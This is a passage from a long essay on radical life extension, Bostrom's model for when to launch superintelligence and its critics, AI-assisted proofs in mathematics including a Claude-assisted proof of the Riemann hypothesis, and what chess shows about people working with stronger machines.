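In 2004 de Grey wrote that, with perhaps $100 million a year of well-directed funding, researchers would probably learn within ten years to triple the remaining life of mice that had already reached two-thirds of their normal lifespan. He thought this result would convince the public that radical life extension was coming. More than 20 years later, the best comparable experiments fall far short. Rapamycin, given to female mice at about that age, lengthened their remaining life by roughly 40%, whereas tripling it would require a 200% increase. De Grey could fairly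 answer that his prediction depended on the funding, but the miss is still a reason for caution about his later dates.

The science writer Andrew Steele (2026), in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)*, puts more weight on how much time younger people have. The average person in the world is about 30 and has more than 40 years left. Treatments could arrive one at a time, each soon enough to keep a person alive until the next. A child born in the 1950s might have escaped polio thanks to a new vaccine, avoided a heart attack in the 2000s by taking statins, and lived to receive a new cancer treatment in the 2020s.

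Steele points to several recent advances, including a gene-editing treatment that sharply lowers cholesterol and insulin-producing cells grown from stem cells. In a trial of those cells, 10 of 12 people with type 1 diabetes no longer needed injections. But each of these treats a single disease. Newsbomb's *Μπορεί οι σημερινοί κάτω των 50 να ζήσουν πολύ περισσότερο* cautions that they don't show that ageing itself is reversible, and that 50 is not a scientifically established cut-off. It also cites a trial in which two years of eating less slowed one DNA-based measure of ageing by 2–3% but did not significantly improve two other measures.

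Steele's choice of 50 is reasonable if escape velocity arrives within about 40 years, since 62% of today's 50-year-olds would live to see it in the calculation above. His examples give little reason to expect it by then, because the person saved by a vaccine, statins and a cancer drug lived through decades when life expectancy rose by only a couple of months a year.

### Why many biologists reject the idea

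A critique of de Grey's programme, published on BreakerMag's site, argues that natural selection does not favour keeping one part of the body sound long after the others have failed, so all the causes of ageing should become dangerous at about the same time. Curing one would then extend life only a little, because another would soon kill the patient.

Under the Gompertz law, if seven kinds of damage each caused a seventh of deaths at every adult age, curing three would add about six years of life. Curing six would add about 22, close to the 20 years that de Grey wanted from the first generation of therapies. Escape velocity therefore remains possible under this critique, but researchers may need to cure nearly every kind of damage before anyone gains enough time to wait for the rest.

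According to the same critique, the comparison with a rocket is misleading. Gravity weakens as a rocket climbs, so a fast enough rocket will never fall back. Nothing comparable makes ageing easier to treat in someone who has already lived to 150. Treatment may get harder, since the patient would have problems no doctor had seen before and the simplest repairs would already be in use. De Grey answers that researchers would foresee these problems and get better at treating them in advance.

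Mutations may also limit lifespan. Cells copy their DNA imperfectly throughout life, and the errors build up. *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan* estimates that if medicine removed every other cause of ageing, half of people would still die by an age between 146 and 194. This assumes that doctors don't transplant organs or reduce the build-up of mutations, and anyone trying to repair ageing would attempt both. The estimate is still a useful warning about therapies such as partial reprogramming, which can't correct the DNA sequence.

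Olshansky, whose data show the slowdown in life expectancy, called escape velocity "voodoo demography" when speaking to Popular Mechanics in November 2026, 24tv reports. The article adds that nobody can prove a treatment gives people 20 more years until some people have lived them. Even if humanity reached escape velocity in 2032, nobody could confirm it that year.

*Ethics of a long life* says that mainstream research on ageing does not aim to extend life radically, and that predicting someone alive today will reach 1,000 distracts from more immediate problems. *Lifetime and world-time in accelerated medicine* argues that such forecasts console by fitting the world's progress into the forecaster's own lifetime. Kurzweil is 78, so his date of 2032 would come just in time for him. That timing is a reason to give his evidence more weight than his confidence, though it doesn't make him wrong.

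### Preserving the brain

For people who die too early, the main fallback is brain preservation. Soon after death, technicians use chemicals, cold or both to stop the brain from decaying, in the hope that future technology can revive the person or run a copy of the brain as software. This depends on long-term memories being stored mainly in the connections between nerve cells, which don't disappear as soon as the heart stops. Researchers who work on preservation asked neuroscientists how likely a well-preserved brain would be to keep its long-term memories, and the median estimate was 40%. Doctors typically gave a 25% chance that reviving such a patient would ever be possible. These guesses assume good preservation, which many people may not get because they die suddenly or after their brains have gone without oxygen for too long. Nobody has revived a preserved person or read a memory from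 a preserved brain, and very few people have signed up. If preservation worked, a dying person could wait for decades of careful research, which would weaken the case for hurrying.

### Bostrom's case for accepting a large risk

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from illness and ageing. Bostrom (2026) uses this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to argue that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal illness than like Russian roulette, the common comparison, because refusing to build it, unlike refusing to play roulette, still leaves people to die of old age. DNA India's *How long can you live?* quotes him as saying that each year of delay means millions of deaths.

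The paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts the interests of people who already exist but not of those who might be born later. It assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level for a healthy young adult in a rich country. When the yearly risk is constant, average remaining life is one divided by that risk, which here is 1 / 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left.

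Let *x* be the chance that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching then gives an average of (1 – *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%. Bostrom also allows for a change in the quality of life. If *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the values of a year of life before and after, launching increases expected quality-adjusted life when

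*x* < 1 – (*q*₀ · *m*₁) / (*q*₁ · *m*₀)

The 1,400-year figure is arithmetic and doesn't show whether such medicine is possible. Fight Aging!'s *Where Does the 5000 Year Life Span Figure Come From?* instead starts from the 2001 risk of dying of an injury, 1 in 1,781, which gives an average lifespan of about 1,800 years. The table shows how the acceptable risk depends on the size of the potential gain.

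| What success brings | Average years left | Acceptable risk | If life is also twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 extra years | 60 | 33% | 67% |
| An end to all ageing except mutations | about 140 | 71% | 86% |
| The death rate of an American aged 30 | about 800 | 95% | 98% |
| The death rate of a healthy 20-year-old | 1,400 | 97% | 99% |

Beyond a few centuries, extra years hardly affect the answer, and how much people care about the distant future matters far more. If they value each year of life 3% less than the year before, the 97% threshold falls to 44%, because most of the 1,400 years then count for almost nothing. Bostrom introduces this kind of discounting later in the paper, but the 97% figure doesn't include it, so readers who remember only that figure will overestimate how strongly his framework favours gambling.

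### When to launch

Few people propose giving up superintelligence for ever, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait. In his model, research lowers the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year while people go on dying at 2.5% a year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the fall in risk outweighs the chance of dying in the meantime. The best waiting time is

*t* = (1 / *r*) · ln [ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ – *m*₁) ]

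Here *p*₀ is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and *r* is the rate at which research lowers it. When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the model favours launching at once. The formula gives these waiting times in years:

| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
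| 20% | 0 | 0 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 18.0 | 9.4 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

The model's waits are longest when research moves at a moderate speed, because very fast research makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow research makes it hardly worthwhile. If the risk is 50% today and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch in the model is after 8.8 years, when the risk is still 32%.

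Discounting the future by 3% a year lengthens that wait to 15.3 years, because it reduces the value of a successful launch but leaves most of the near-term danger. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the wait drops to 5.7 years, because people who discount the future want the better life sooner. The effect of quality is limited, and in this example even a perfect life afterwards would not justify an immediate launch at a risk above 52%.

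Bostrom also allows for people caring less about their thousandth year than their fortieth. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. When he includes an estimate of this caution from health economics, the waits become somewhat longer but the general pattern stays the same.

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate, though. Researchers can study only weaker systems until superintelligence exists. They can then test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research, so Bostrom expects weeks or months of very rapid progress followed by diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment.

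During the pause, developers could let test results decide when to launch. In one version of the model, the initial risk is unknown and could be 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between. Each time research cuts the risk by another fifth, the system takes a test, which it fails with a probability equal to the remaining risk. Developers launch sooner if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Such tests can distinguish a terrible system from a fairly safe one, but rarely a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They are also useless if competition or politics forces a launch regardless of the results.

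The best launch date also depends on a person's age. If the risk is again 50% and falls by 5% a year, Bostrom's formula implies that a 20-year-old with 60 years left should want to wait almost 15 years, while an 80-year-old with 9.4 years left should want to launch now. He thinks that giving extra weight to the worst-off, as many ethical theories do, would favour an earlier launch, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait.

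Bostrom says that his models alone don't support any specific policy, including a particular pause. A government ban might push the work into military projects or less careful countries, or become permanent. He is more sympathetic to a leading developer using its lead to pause and work on safety, since that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he notes that current leads last only a few months, which is shorter than many of the pauses that are optimal in his models.

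### Objections to the timing model

The most common complaint is that assuming the person-affecting view settles the answer in advance. If extinction matters only because it kills the people alive at the time, longer lives for the present generation can justify risking humanity's whole future. A year's delay gives each living person a 2.5% chance of missing out on 1,400 years of life, an expected loss of about 35 years. To make up for this, the delay must reduce the risk of extinction by about 2.5 percentage points. Suppose instead that future lives count equally, and that humanity would last another 10,000 years at its present size if it avoided extinction. A reduction of about 0.3 points would then be enough.

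In online discussions of the paper, Bostrom replied that he regards the person-affecting view as only one part of a reasonable morality, worth studying separately, as he did with the interests of future people in earlier papers. He also argued that governments act more like guardians of their present citizens than of everyone who might ever live. This is a fair defence of the method but a weaker defence of the surgery comparison, which the paper presents as the right way to think about superintelligence in general, because a patient's death in surgery doesn't also prevent all future generations from existing.

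Besides their own survival, many people alive now want their children to outlive them and humanity to continue. The paper considers love for relatives and finds that its effects roughly cancel out, because old people who would wait for their grandchildren's sake offset young people who would hurry for their grandparents'. But it leaves out the wish for humanity to continue, which almost always favours caution. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes and said they need a separate analysis.

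Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk of catastrophe could also stand for the expected share of people who die. His simplest model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people, with the remaining 3% living for 1,400 years. Most people would find the certain deaths monstrous, but about 240 million people would survive to carry on. Anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should therefore consider a 97% chance that everyone dies even worse.

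Bostrom answered that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of humanity may be morally different from letting a technology develop, and that the killing would create extreme inequality between the dead and the survivors. Those differences are real, but they don't answer the point about extinction. The problem also remains in his more careful models, such as the one in which the best choice is to launch at a 32% risk of killing everyone.

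The models also leave out outcomes worse than death. In them, a launch either kills everyone or gives everyone a long life worth living. If a small group used superintelligence to dominate everyone else for centuries, living longer could be worse for the people under its control. Even a modest chance of this would lower the acceptable risk.

The objection most relevant to ageing research is that people might live much longer without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that this would favour waiting. He says that if doctors were about to slow age-related decline by 90%, it might make sense to postpone superintelligence for 50 years, since most people could expect to live to see it. He also models a case where the risk of death drops to its lowest level as soon as superintelligence becomes possible. With 3% discounting, this makes the recommended pauses longer, but not dramatically.

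Critics reply that he examines the speed of safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely such a medical advance is. Even a much smaller advance would matter. If ordinary medicine raised average remaining life from 40 to 80 years, the best wait in the example with a 50% starting risk would grow from 8.8 years to about 19, and the risk at launch would fall from 32% to 18%.

In the discussions, Bostrom said that progress in longevity medicine has been slow but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He saw this as another reason to pause late rather than now. The record of ageing drugs and clinical trials so far supports his caution about medicine. But better treatments for ageing would help people alive today without putting everyone at risk, and each success would make it easier to wait for a safer superintelligence.

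## Mathematics in 2026: discoveries nobody yet understood

People who live long enough to live alongside a superintelligence may find that machines make the discoveries and people can't understand them. The best real example so far comes from mathematics. In 2026, AI settled several of the field's most famous problems, and in November a mathematician published a proof of the most famous one, although neither he nor anyone else fully understood the proof.

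### From contest problems to famous ones

In January 2026, the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt judged that AI could solve problems at about the level of a math contest, according to Alberto (2026) in *The Month AI Conquered Math*. Four months later, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture by finding an infinite family of point arrangements with more pairs exactly one unit apart than the best ones known before.

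By July, someone using Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which use polynomials to move each point of a space to another point. According to the conjecture, if such a map changes all volumes by the same factor, another polynomial map can undo it. A counterexample must send two different points to the same place, so no map can undo it, and anyone who knows some algebra can check whether it does. Fields Medalist Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that this one was extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to be found by brute force.

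The autumn's results were harder to understand. Moskowitz reported that on 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, sometimes predict infinite speeds. About 10,000 of the company's AI agents had worked on it. Nearly a month later, mathematicians were still trying to work out whether the proof added anything to human understanding, according to Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis*.

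On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026) that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

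Tao (2026) complains in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that companies rarely give the number of attempts and announce successes more readily than failures. He prefers the evidence from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute problems they have solved but never posted online. In its second batch, four AI systems built on publicly available models tried ten problems. Expert referees passed at least one solution to seven of the ten problems, and the computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

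### What Riemann conjectured

Prime numbers, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves, become rarer as numbers get larger. They make up 25% of the numbers up to 100 but only 7.8% of those up to a million. Near a large number *t*, about one number in ln *t* is prime. Adding up these chances gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to *x*:

Li(*x*) = ∫₂ˣ d*t* / ln *t*

There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the estimate is too high by about 130. Up to a trillion, there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the estimate is too high by about 38,000. Both errors are well below the square root of *x*, which is 1,000 and a million respectively. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than √*x*.

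In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to complex values of *s*. He conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only where the real part of *s* is ½. Each zero adds a wave to the error in estimates of the number of primes up to *x*. The wave from a zero with real part *β* grows roughly like *x* to the power *β*. If every *β* is ½, the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be.

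Computers had checked trillions of zeros without finding an exception, but checking examples could not prove the general claim. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that *β* always stays below some fixed number less than 1. Jonathan Keating of Oxford says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that he had never expected to see even that in his lifetime.

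### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

Levent Alpöge, a 34-year-old number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* recounts that after graduating from Harvard he told CNN Türk that solving it was his dream. He posted a four-page note and a large body of computer code, and credited the result to himself and Claude. Extracts from the note appear on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Its timeline runs from OpenAI's announcement on 6 October to 16 November.

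Alpöge started from an argument that Sergei Stepanov found in 1969. It proves a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis in an easier setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method counts the solutions of an equation indirectly, by constructing a polynomial that equals zero several times over at each solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 can equal zero at most 1,000 times, counting repeats, so if it equals zero ten times over at every solution, the equation has at most 100 solutions. The number of repeats at each solution is called its multiplicity, and a higher multiplicity gives a tighter limit.

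Mathematicians produce multiplicity with calculus, which works on polynomials but not on whole numbers. Alpöge had seen two different ideas combine in a simplified problem, and he steered the work towards a setting where they might combine again. The substitute for multiplicity was a chain of theta lifts, transformations that each imitate multiplicity. Claude then suggested that the chain should have √*X* links for a weighted count of the primes up to *X*, or a million links for the primes up to a trillion. Alpöge writes that Claude made tens of suggestions like this and "far outpaced me near the finish line".

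He also admits in a footnote that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that his description of them comes from a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense". Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a news report in which the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared him to a skilful jockey on a really fast horse.

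Alpöge wrote the only detailed account of who did what, and he works for the company that sells Claude. But he gave away much of the credit, even though he had an obvious reason to claim more of it. By the standard of full participation, he contributed a great deal to the discovery but only partly understood it.

### Certain but unexplained

The proof is written in Lean, a software proof assistant that checks every logical step. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines in 175,187 files. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 20 months to finish.

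Lean can confirm that an argument proves a given statement, but people have to check that it is the statement they care about. Volunteers therefore compared Alpöge's theorem with the definition of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that experts have reviewed. They then ran the proof through several independent checkers. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of these come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false argument. On 21 November, a day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof.

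The Riemann hypothesis is therefore proved. Alpöge's code also covers the generalised form, so the many results that mathematicians had shown would follow from either one are now proved too.

Alpöge said there was no ordinary paper because a machine-written draft had come to more than 250,000 unreadable pages. Newspapers around the world repeated the figure. On 23 November he said the figure had been a joke and apologised, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He had still not released a readable version of any length.

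"At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," said Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a leading advocate of Lean, quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026). A proof can be correct without showing why a theorem is true. A list of every turn between Lisbon and Moscow would get a driver there, and a computer could check that each turn was legal, but the list and the check wouldn't show why the route goes north of the Alps. In *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told the Associated Press that he would normally gain a deep understanding of a theorem by checking its proof line by line. Lean had already checked this proof, but he still had to work to understand the theorem.

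### The next ten days

Mathematicians began that work at once. Tao calls it digestion, which covers everything that turns a correct proof into something people understand, teach and use. The table draws on reports from McBurnett, Techno-Science, HeadTopics (*Riemann hypothesis*) and Root.cz (*Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*).

| What appeared | Who directed it | What AI did |
|---|---|---|
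| A readable Lean proof of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000 | Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic | Claude wrote the code and the explanations |
| A 265-page exposition, then a 45-page outline of the shorter proof | Michael Rubinstein, University of Waterloo | Claude, Codex and Gemini wrote the exposition |
| A 73-page readable account | Jimmie Adriazola, Arizona State University | Claude drafted it |
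| An interactive map of the proof, linked to the code, and a 1,155-page exposition | Bartosz Naskręcki | AI did a large part of the exposition |

The readable Lean version is about 58 times shorter than the original, so most of the 17 million lines were clutter. Even without clutter, formal proofs are usually longer than ordinary ones. The ratio of the two lengths is called the de Bruijn factor (Computational Complexity, 2026). According to the same blog, when Tao wanted to put one of his own joint proofs into Lean a few years ago, he needed a team of volunteers to fill in the details.

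Rubinstein's analysis reduces the central argument to 15 steps. One of the main ideas is to build mathematical objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. In the simplest case, a whole number divisible by a million must be either zero or at least a million in size. The proof uses a far more elaborate version of this constraint to limit how unevenly the primes can be spread. This explanation begins to answer Buzzard, though the 265-page exposition still lacks readable proofs of some intermediate results. Adriazola states exactly which steps are taken on trust in the account.

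On 29 November the company Axiom extended the method to two large families of other number fields. A number field is a system of numbers made by adding a number such as √2 or √–1 to the ordinary fractions, and each has its own primes and its own zeta function. The extension assumes three published theorems that nobody has yet formalized in Lean for this purpose.

AI also helped to check a rival attempted proof. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, colleagues of the independent mathematician Alessandro Masullo released a 940-page draft that he had been writing without AI for almost 12 years. Masullo said it was not fit for publication, but his former supervisor, Brian Conrad of Stanford, thought it credible. About 90 people and their coding agents then translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also found an error that might have taken a journal years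 to discover. The argument relied on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself, so it assumed what it was meant to prove.

McBurnett writes that AI did much of the searching, drafting and formalising behind all these efforts. People chose the tasks, directed the systems and decided what still needed explaining. That is real participation, but less than a reader might assume from the number of pages. People gain understanding from an AI-written exposition only when they read and follow it, and Root.cz reports that by 1 December no one had completed a full independent review of the longest ones.

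Two earlier cases are better evidence that people can catch up. OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis was 49 pages long, and a few weeks later Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had condensed the argument to half a page. In August, Claude had tried more than 600 approaches to the Riemann hypothesis without proving it, but it made a large advance on a related problem. According to Anthropic, Claude recommended that a human number theorist check the result. Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine then confirmed it by a more intuitive method and learned something new about how primes are distributed. He compared Claude to heavy machinery that pulls a treasure out of an archaeological site, whereas people would dig slowly to learn how it got there.

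### Tao's five stages

Tao wrote his essay before the Riemann proof, and less than six weeks before the proof was announced, he still thought one might come around 2050. His essay doesn't depend on that forecast, because he asks readers to assume that AI will become good at research and then to decide what mathematicians want from solving a problem. His answer has five stages.

| Stage | What it provides | The Riemann proof by early December |
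|---|---|---|
| Generation | A possible proof | Claude and Alpöge produced one in under six weeks |
| Verification | Confidence that it is correct | Lean checkers and volunteers took a day |
| Exposition | A clear account for other people | AI has written drafts, with gaps |
| Publication | Acceptance by other mathematicians as part of the field | Still to come |
| Canonicalization | A settled place in textbooks and reference works | Still to come |

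Until now, a mathematician who solved a hard problem generally also understood the solution, wrote it up and taught the method to students. The profession could therefore reward people for being first, and the other work got done with little extra reward. AI separates solving a problem from these other stages. Tao expects proofs to accumulate faster than people can check them, and then faster than people can explain, referee or absorb them.

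Tao expects AI to get much better at exposition, but he worries that its writing can be too smooth, because it might present the routine steps and the crucial one as equally easy. When a human author adds an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, readers learn which part was difficult. As a student, Tao came to understand how Jean Bourgain thought by struggling angrily through his papers.

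Tao expects the last two stages to stay human. AI can filter out bad submissions, but authors and their tools can't make other people accept a result and use it in their own work. Canonicalization means restating a theorem in its natural generality, connecting it to related results and finding "its right proof rather than its first proof". This takes broad agreement, which forms slowly, and Tao considers it the most valuable stage. He points out that AI learned its mathematics from the textbooks this process produced.

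Tao is right about acceptance almost by definition, because a result accepted only by machines would not be accepted by mathematicians. But that doesn't guarantee people much of a role, since referees could come to approve whatever an AI recommends. His case for canonicalization is weaker. People may have to agree on what belongs in a textbook, but AI can do much of the work of finding a better proof. Claude removed more than 98% of its own first proof within five days, and Lean confirmed that nothing essential was missing.

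### What a proof is for

Tao would consider a proof incomplete if no human could explain it, even after formal verification. He suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they could give a clear, expert-level talk about it. Alpöge, by his own account, could not have given such a talk on 20 November. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede similarly hold that a proof must give people understanding.

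Mathematicians have accepted exceptions before. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by having a computer check well over a thousand cases. For decades afterwards nobody found a proof that a person could check by hand, yet textbooks call the result a theorem. The disagreement is partly about the word "proof". Both sides can accept that the Riemann hypothesis is true and that people did not know why in late November, but they disagree about whether Alpöge's work was complete.

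Several mathematicians objected to Alpöge's early release of the proof. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal said that Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible account first, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Early release left others the slow, less rewarded work of making the proof intelligible, and pushed Masullo's unfinished draft into public view. But it also let dozens of people start on that work immediately, and they probably made more progress in ten days than Alpöge could have made alone.

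Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT think the whole system of credit in mathematics has to change. In an essay that McBurnett quotes, they describe an "ownership culture" in which mathematicians compete to be first and gain lasting fame from their theorems. They compare it to a city that uses gold as money until strangers arrive who can make gold from anything. They want mathematicians to value intellectual agency instead, meaning deep understanding, judgement, vision, communication and care for a shared culture. "There is no race with AI to win," they tell young mathematicians. Etingof has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July, though he says he held these views before then.

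Their proposal fits two parts of full participation, understanding and having a say, better than it fits contribution. It also depends on people being needed for the newly valued work. The software engineer Fernando Borretti expects AI to take over each remaining human role in turn, and the year's events give his view some support. A week before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof in about 2035. Two days after the proof, AI was drafting explanations of it. If AI also becomes the best at exposition, shifting rewards to that work will help only for a while. Agency as Etingof and Gerovitch describe it could survive that, since a person can want to understand something that a machine understands better, but exercising it might no longer be a paid profession.

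Others are grieving, including Alpöge, who wrote of losing "a principal guiding light", though he thought something greater was beginning. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that good conjectures are a limited resource. Mathematicians form new ones while struggling with old ones, and the struggle also teaches them which methods are promising. If AI settles the old problems without that struggle, the supply of good conjectures may run out. Tao made a similar complaint about a result of Alpöge and Claude, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did," he said, comparing it to strip-mining a landscape.

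Lamzouri's work is evidence against the bleakest version of this, since Claude's result gave him something new to study. Keating, too, found mostly familiar ideas in OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof, combined in a way nobody had had the courage or foresight to try. His first impression of the Riemann proof was that its ideas were completely different, so mathematicians may have much more to learn from it. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, was excited by the proof but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI.

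Mathematicians have also begun to set rules. The Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June 2026, makes 23 recommendations, including that authors disclose their use of AI, credit the people whose ideas the AI drew on and keep authorship human. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, has not decided whether to pay Alpöge, because it wrote its rules before AI could do such work. Mathematicians can settle these matters among themselves, but they have no comparable say over which problems AI companies work on next or when the companies announce their results.

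### What mathematics can show about other fields

AI will probably overtake people more slowly in other fields than its progress in mathematics suggests. An AI can propose a proof, have Lean check it and try again, thousands of times and at little cost, whereas a drug designer has to wait years to find out whether a drug works. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the kind of intelligence behind the proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding.

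Reliable checking also makes machine-made discoveries easier to understand. When Sernau's group shortened the Riemann proof, they could use Lean to check that it was still valid. A biologist who simplified an AI's theory of ageing would have no such test, and might produce an account that was easy to follow but wrong. In that respect, machine-made discoveries could be harder to understand in biology than in mathematics, even if they came more slowly.

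On the other hand, a lack of understanding can matter less in medicine. Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so they wanted a proof mainly for the explanation. Patients want to get better, and aspirin relieved their pain for some 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it works.

A treatment for ageing could help people who didn't know how it worked, but its worst effects might take decades to appear, and a sound explanation would be one of the few ways to anticipate them. Biologists might have time to find that explanation during human trials, whereas the Riemann proof went from release to certification overnight.

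## Chess, Go and controlled studies of people working with stronger machines

Mathematicians have had less than a year to get used to machines that outdo them, but Go players have had ten years and chess players almost 30, since IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess and Go therefore provide the longest record of what people do once a machine is clearly better than they are. Controlled experiments add direct comparisons of people, machines and the two together on the same task.

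### Chess since the machines won

In 1993, when the best players could still beat any computer, the journalist Frederic Friedel helped collect statistics on chess for a possible sponsor. He republished them in *Historical chess statistics (1)* (2025), and a week later, in *Chess Statistics Today* (2025), he compared them with current figures.

| | 1993 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Players on the main international rating list | 15,139 | 502,209 |
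| Grandmasters | 524 to 547 | 1,730 to 1,800 |
| Average rating of the top 30 | 2661 | 2747 |

The first row overstates the growth. In 1993 a player needed a rating of at least 2000, a very strong club level, to appear on the list. The minimum later fell to 1000 and then rose to 1400 in 2024, according to Lichess' *FIDE Ratings Revisited*, so many of today's rated players would have been too weak for the 1993 list. The threefold rise in grandmasters is better evidence of growth. The higher ratings at the top are harder to interpret, because a rating measures results against other rated players and the whole scale can drift.

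Most chess is now played online. Chess.com, the largest site, had one million members in 2010 and more than 225 million in September 2025, according to its *Chess Stats* page. Many of those accounts are probably idle, but the site's *State of Chess* (2026) reports that people played 23 million games against each other there on 17 February 2026.

People also pay to watch. More than 15,000 fans attended a team league in Mumbai in December 2025, and over 10 million watched it on screens, according to Forbes India's *How The Global Chess League is making the right moves*. During the world championship match between Gukesh Dommaraju and Javokhir Sindarov in November 2026, Indian fans bought tickets to watch the games together while a grandmaster explained the moves, although the official broadcast was free. The New Indian Express' *The rise of chess watchalongs in India* gives a typical ticket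 price of 500 rupees.

These figures show that people will keep playing and watching a game for decades after machines become better at it. They don't establish that chess engines helped make the game more popular, because cheap internet access would probably have done so anyway.

### How long people could help an engine win

After his defeat, Kasparov promoted games in which people could consult computers. In 2005 a "freestyle" tournament let teams use any mixture of people and machines. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* reported that three of the last four teams included grandmasters, but that an unknown team, ZackS, won. ZackS turned out to be two American amateurs with three computers. In an essay quoted in HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)*, Kasparov concluded that weak players with a good method of using their machines could beat both a strong computer and a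 strong player with a worse method.

This story became a popular argument that people would always have something to add, but the statistical evidence is mixed. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances by freestyle teams between 2005 and 2008 with about as many by engines alone in the same years, using a stronger engine from 2013 to evaluate the moves. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose the 2013 engine's preferred move, but their mistakes were slightly larger on average than those of the engines playing alone.

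People kept an advantage for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days to think about each move and may use engines. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, explains how in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. In one game, the engines of the time recommended a line that would leave him a pawn ahead, but Edwards realised that his opponent could then block the position and draw. He chose a different move, which led to an ending he could win, although the win was too many moves ahead for the engines to find. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian champion with a move he had prepared in advance and then checked by computer.

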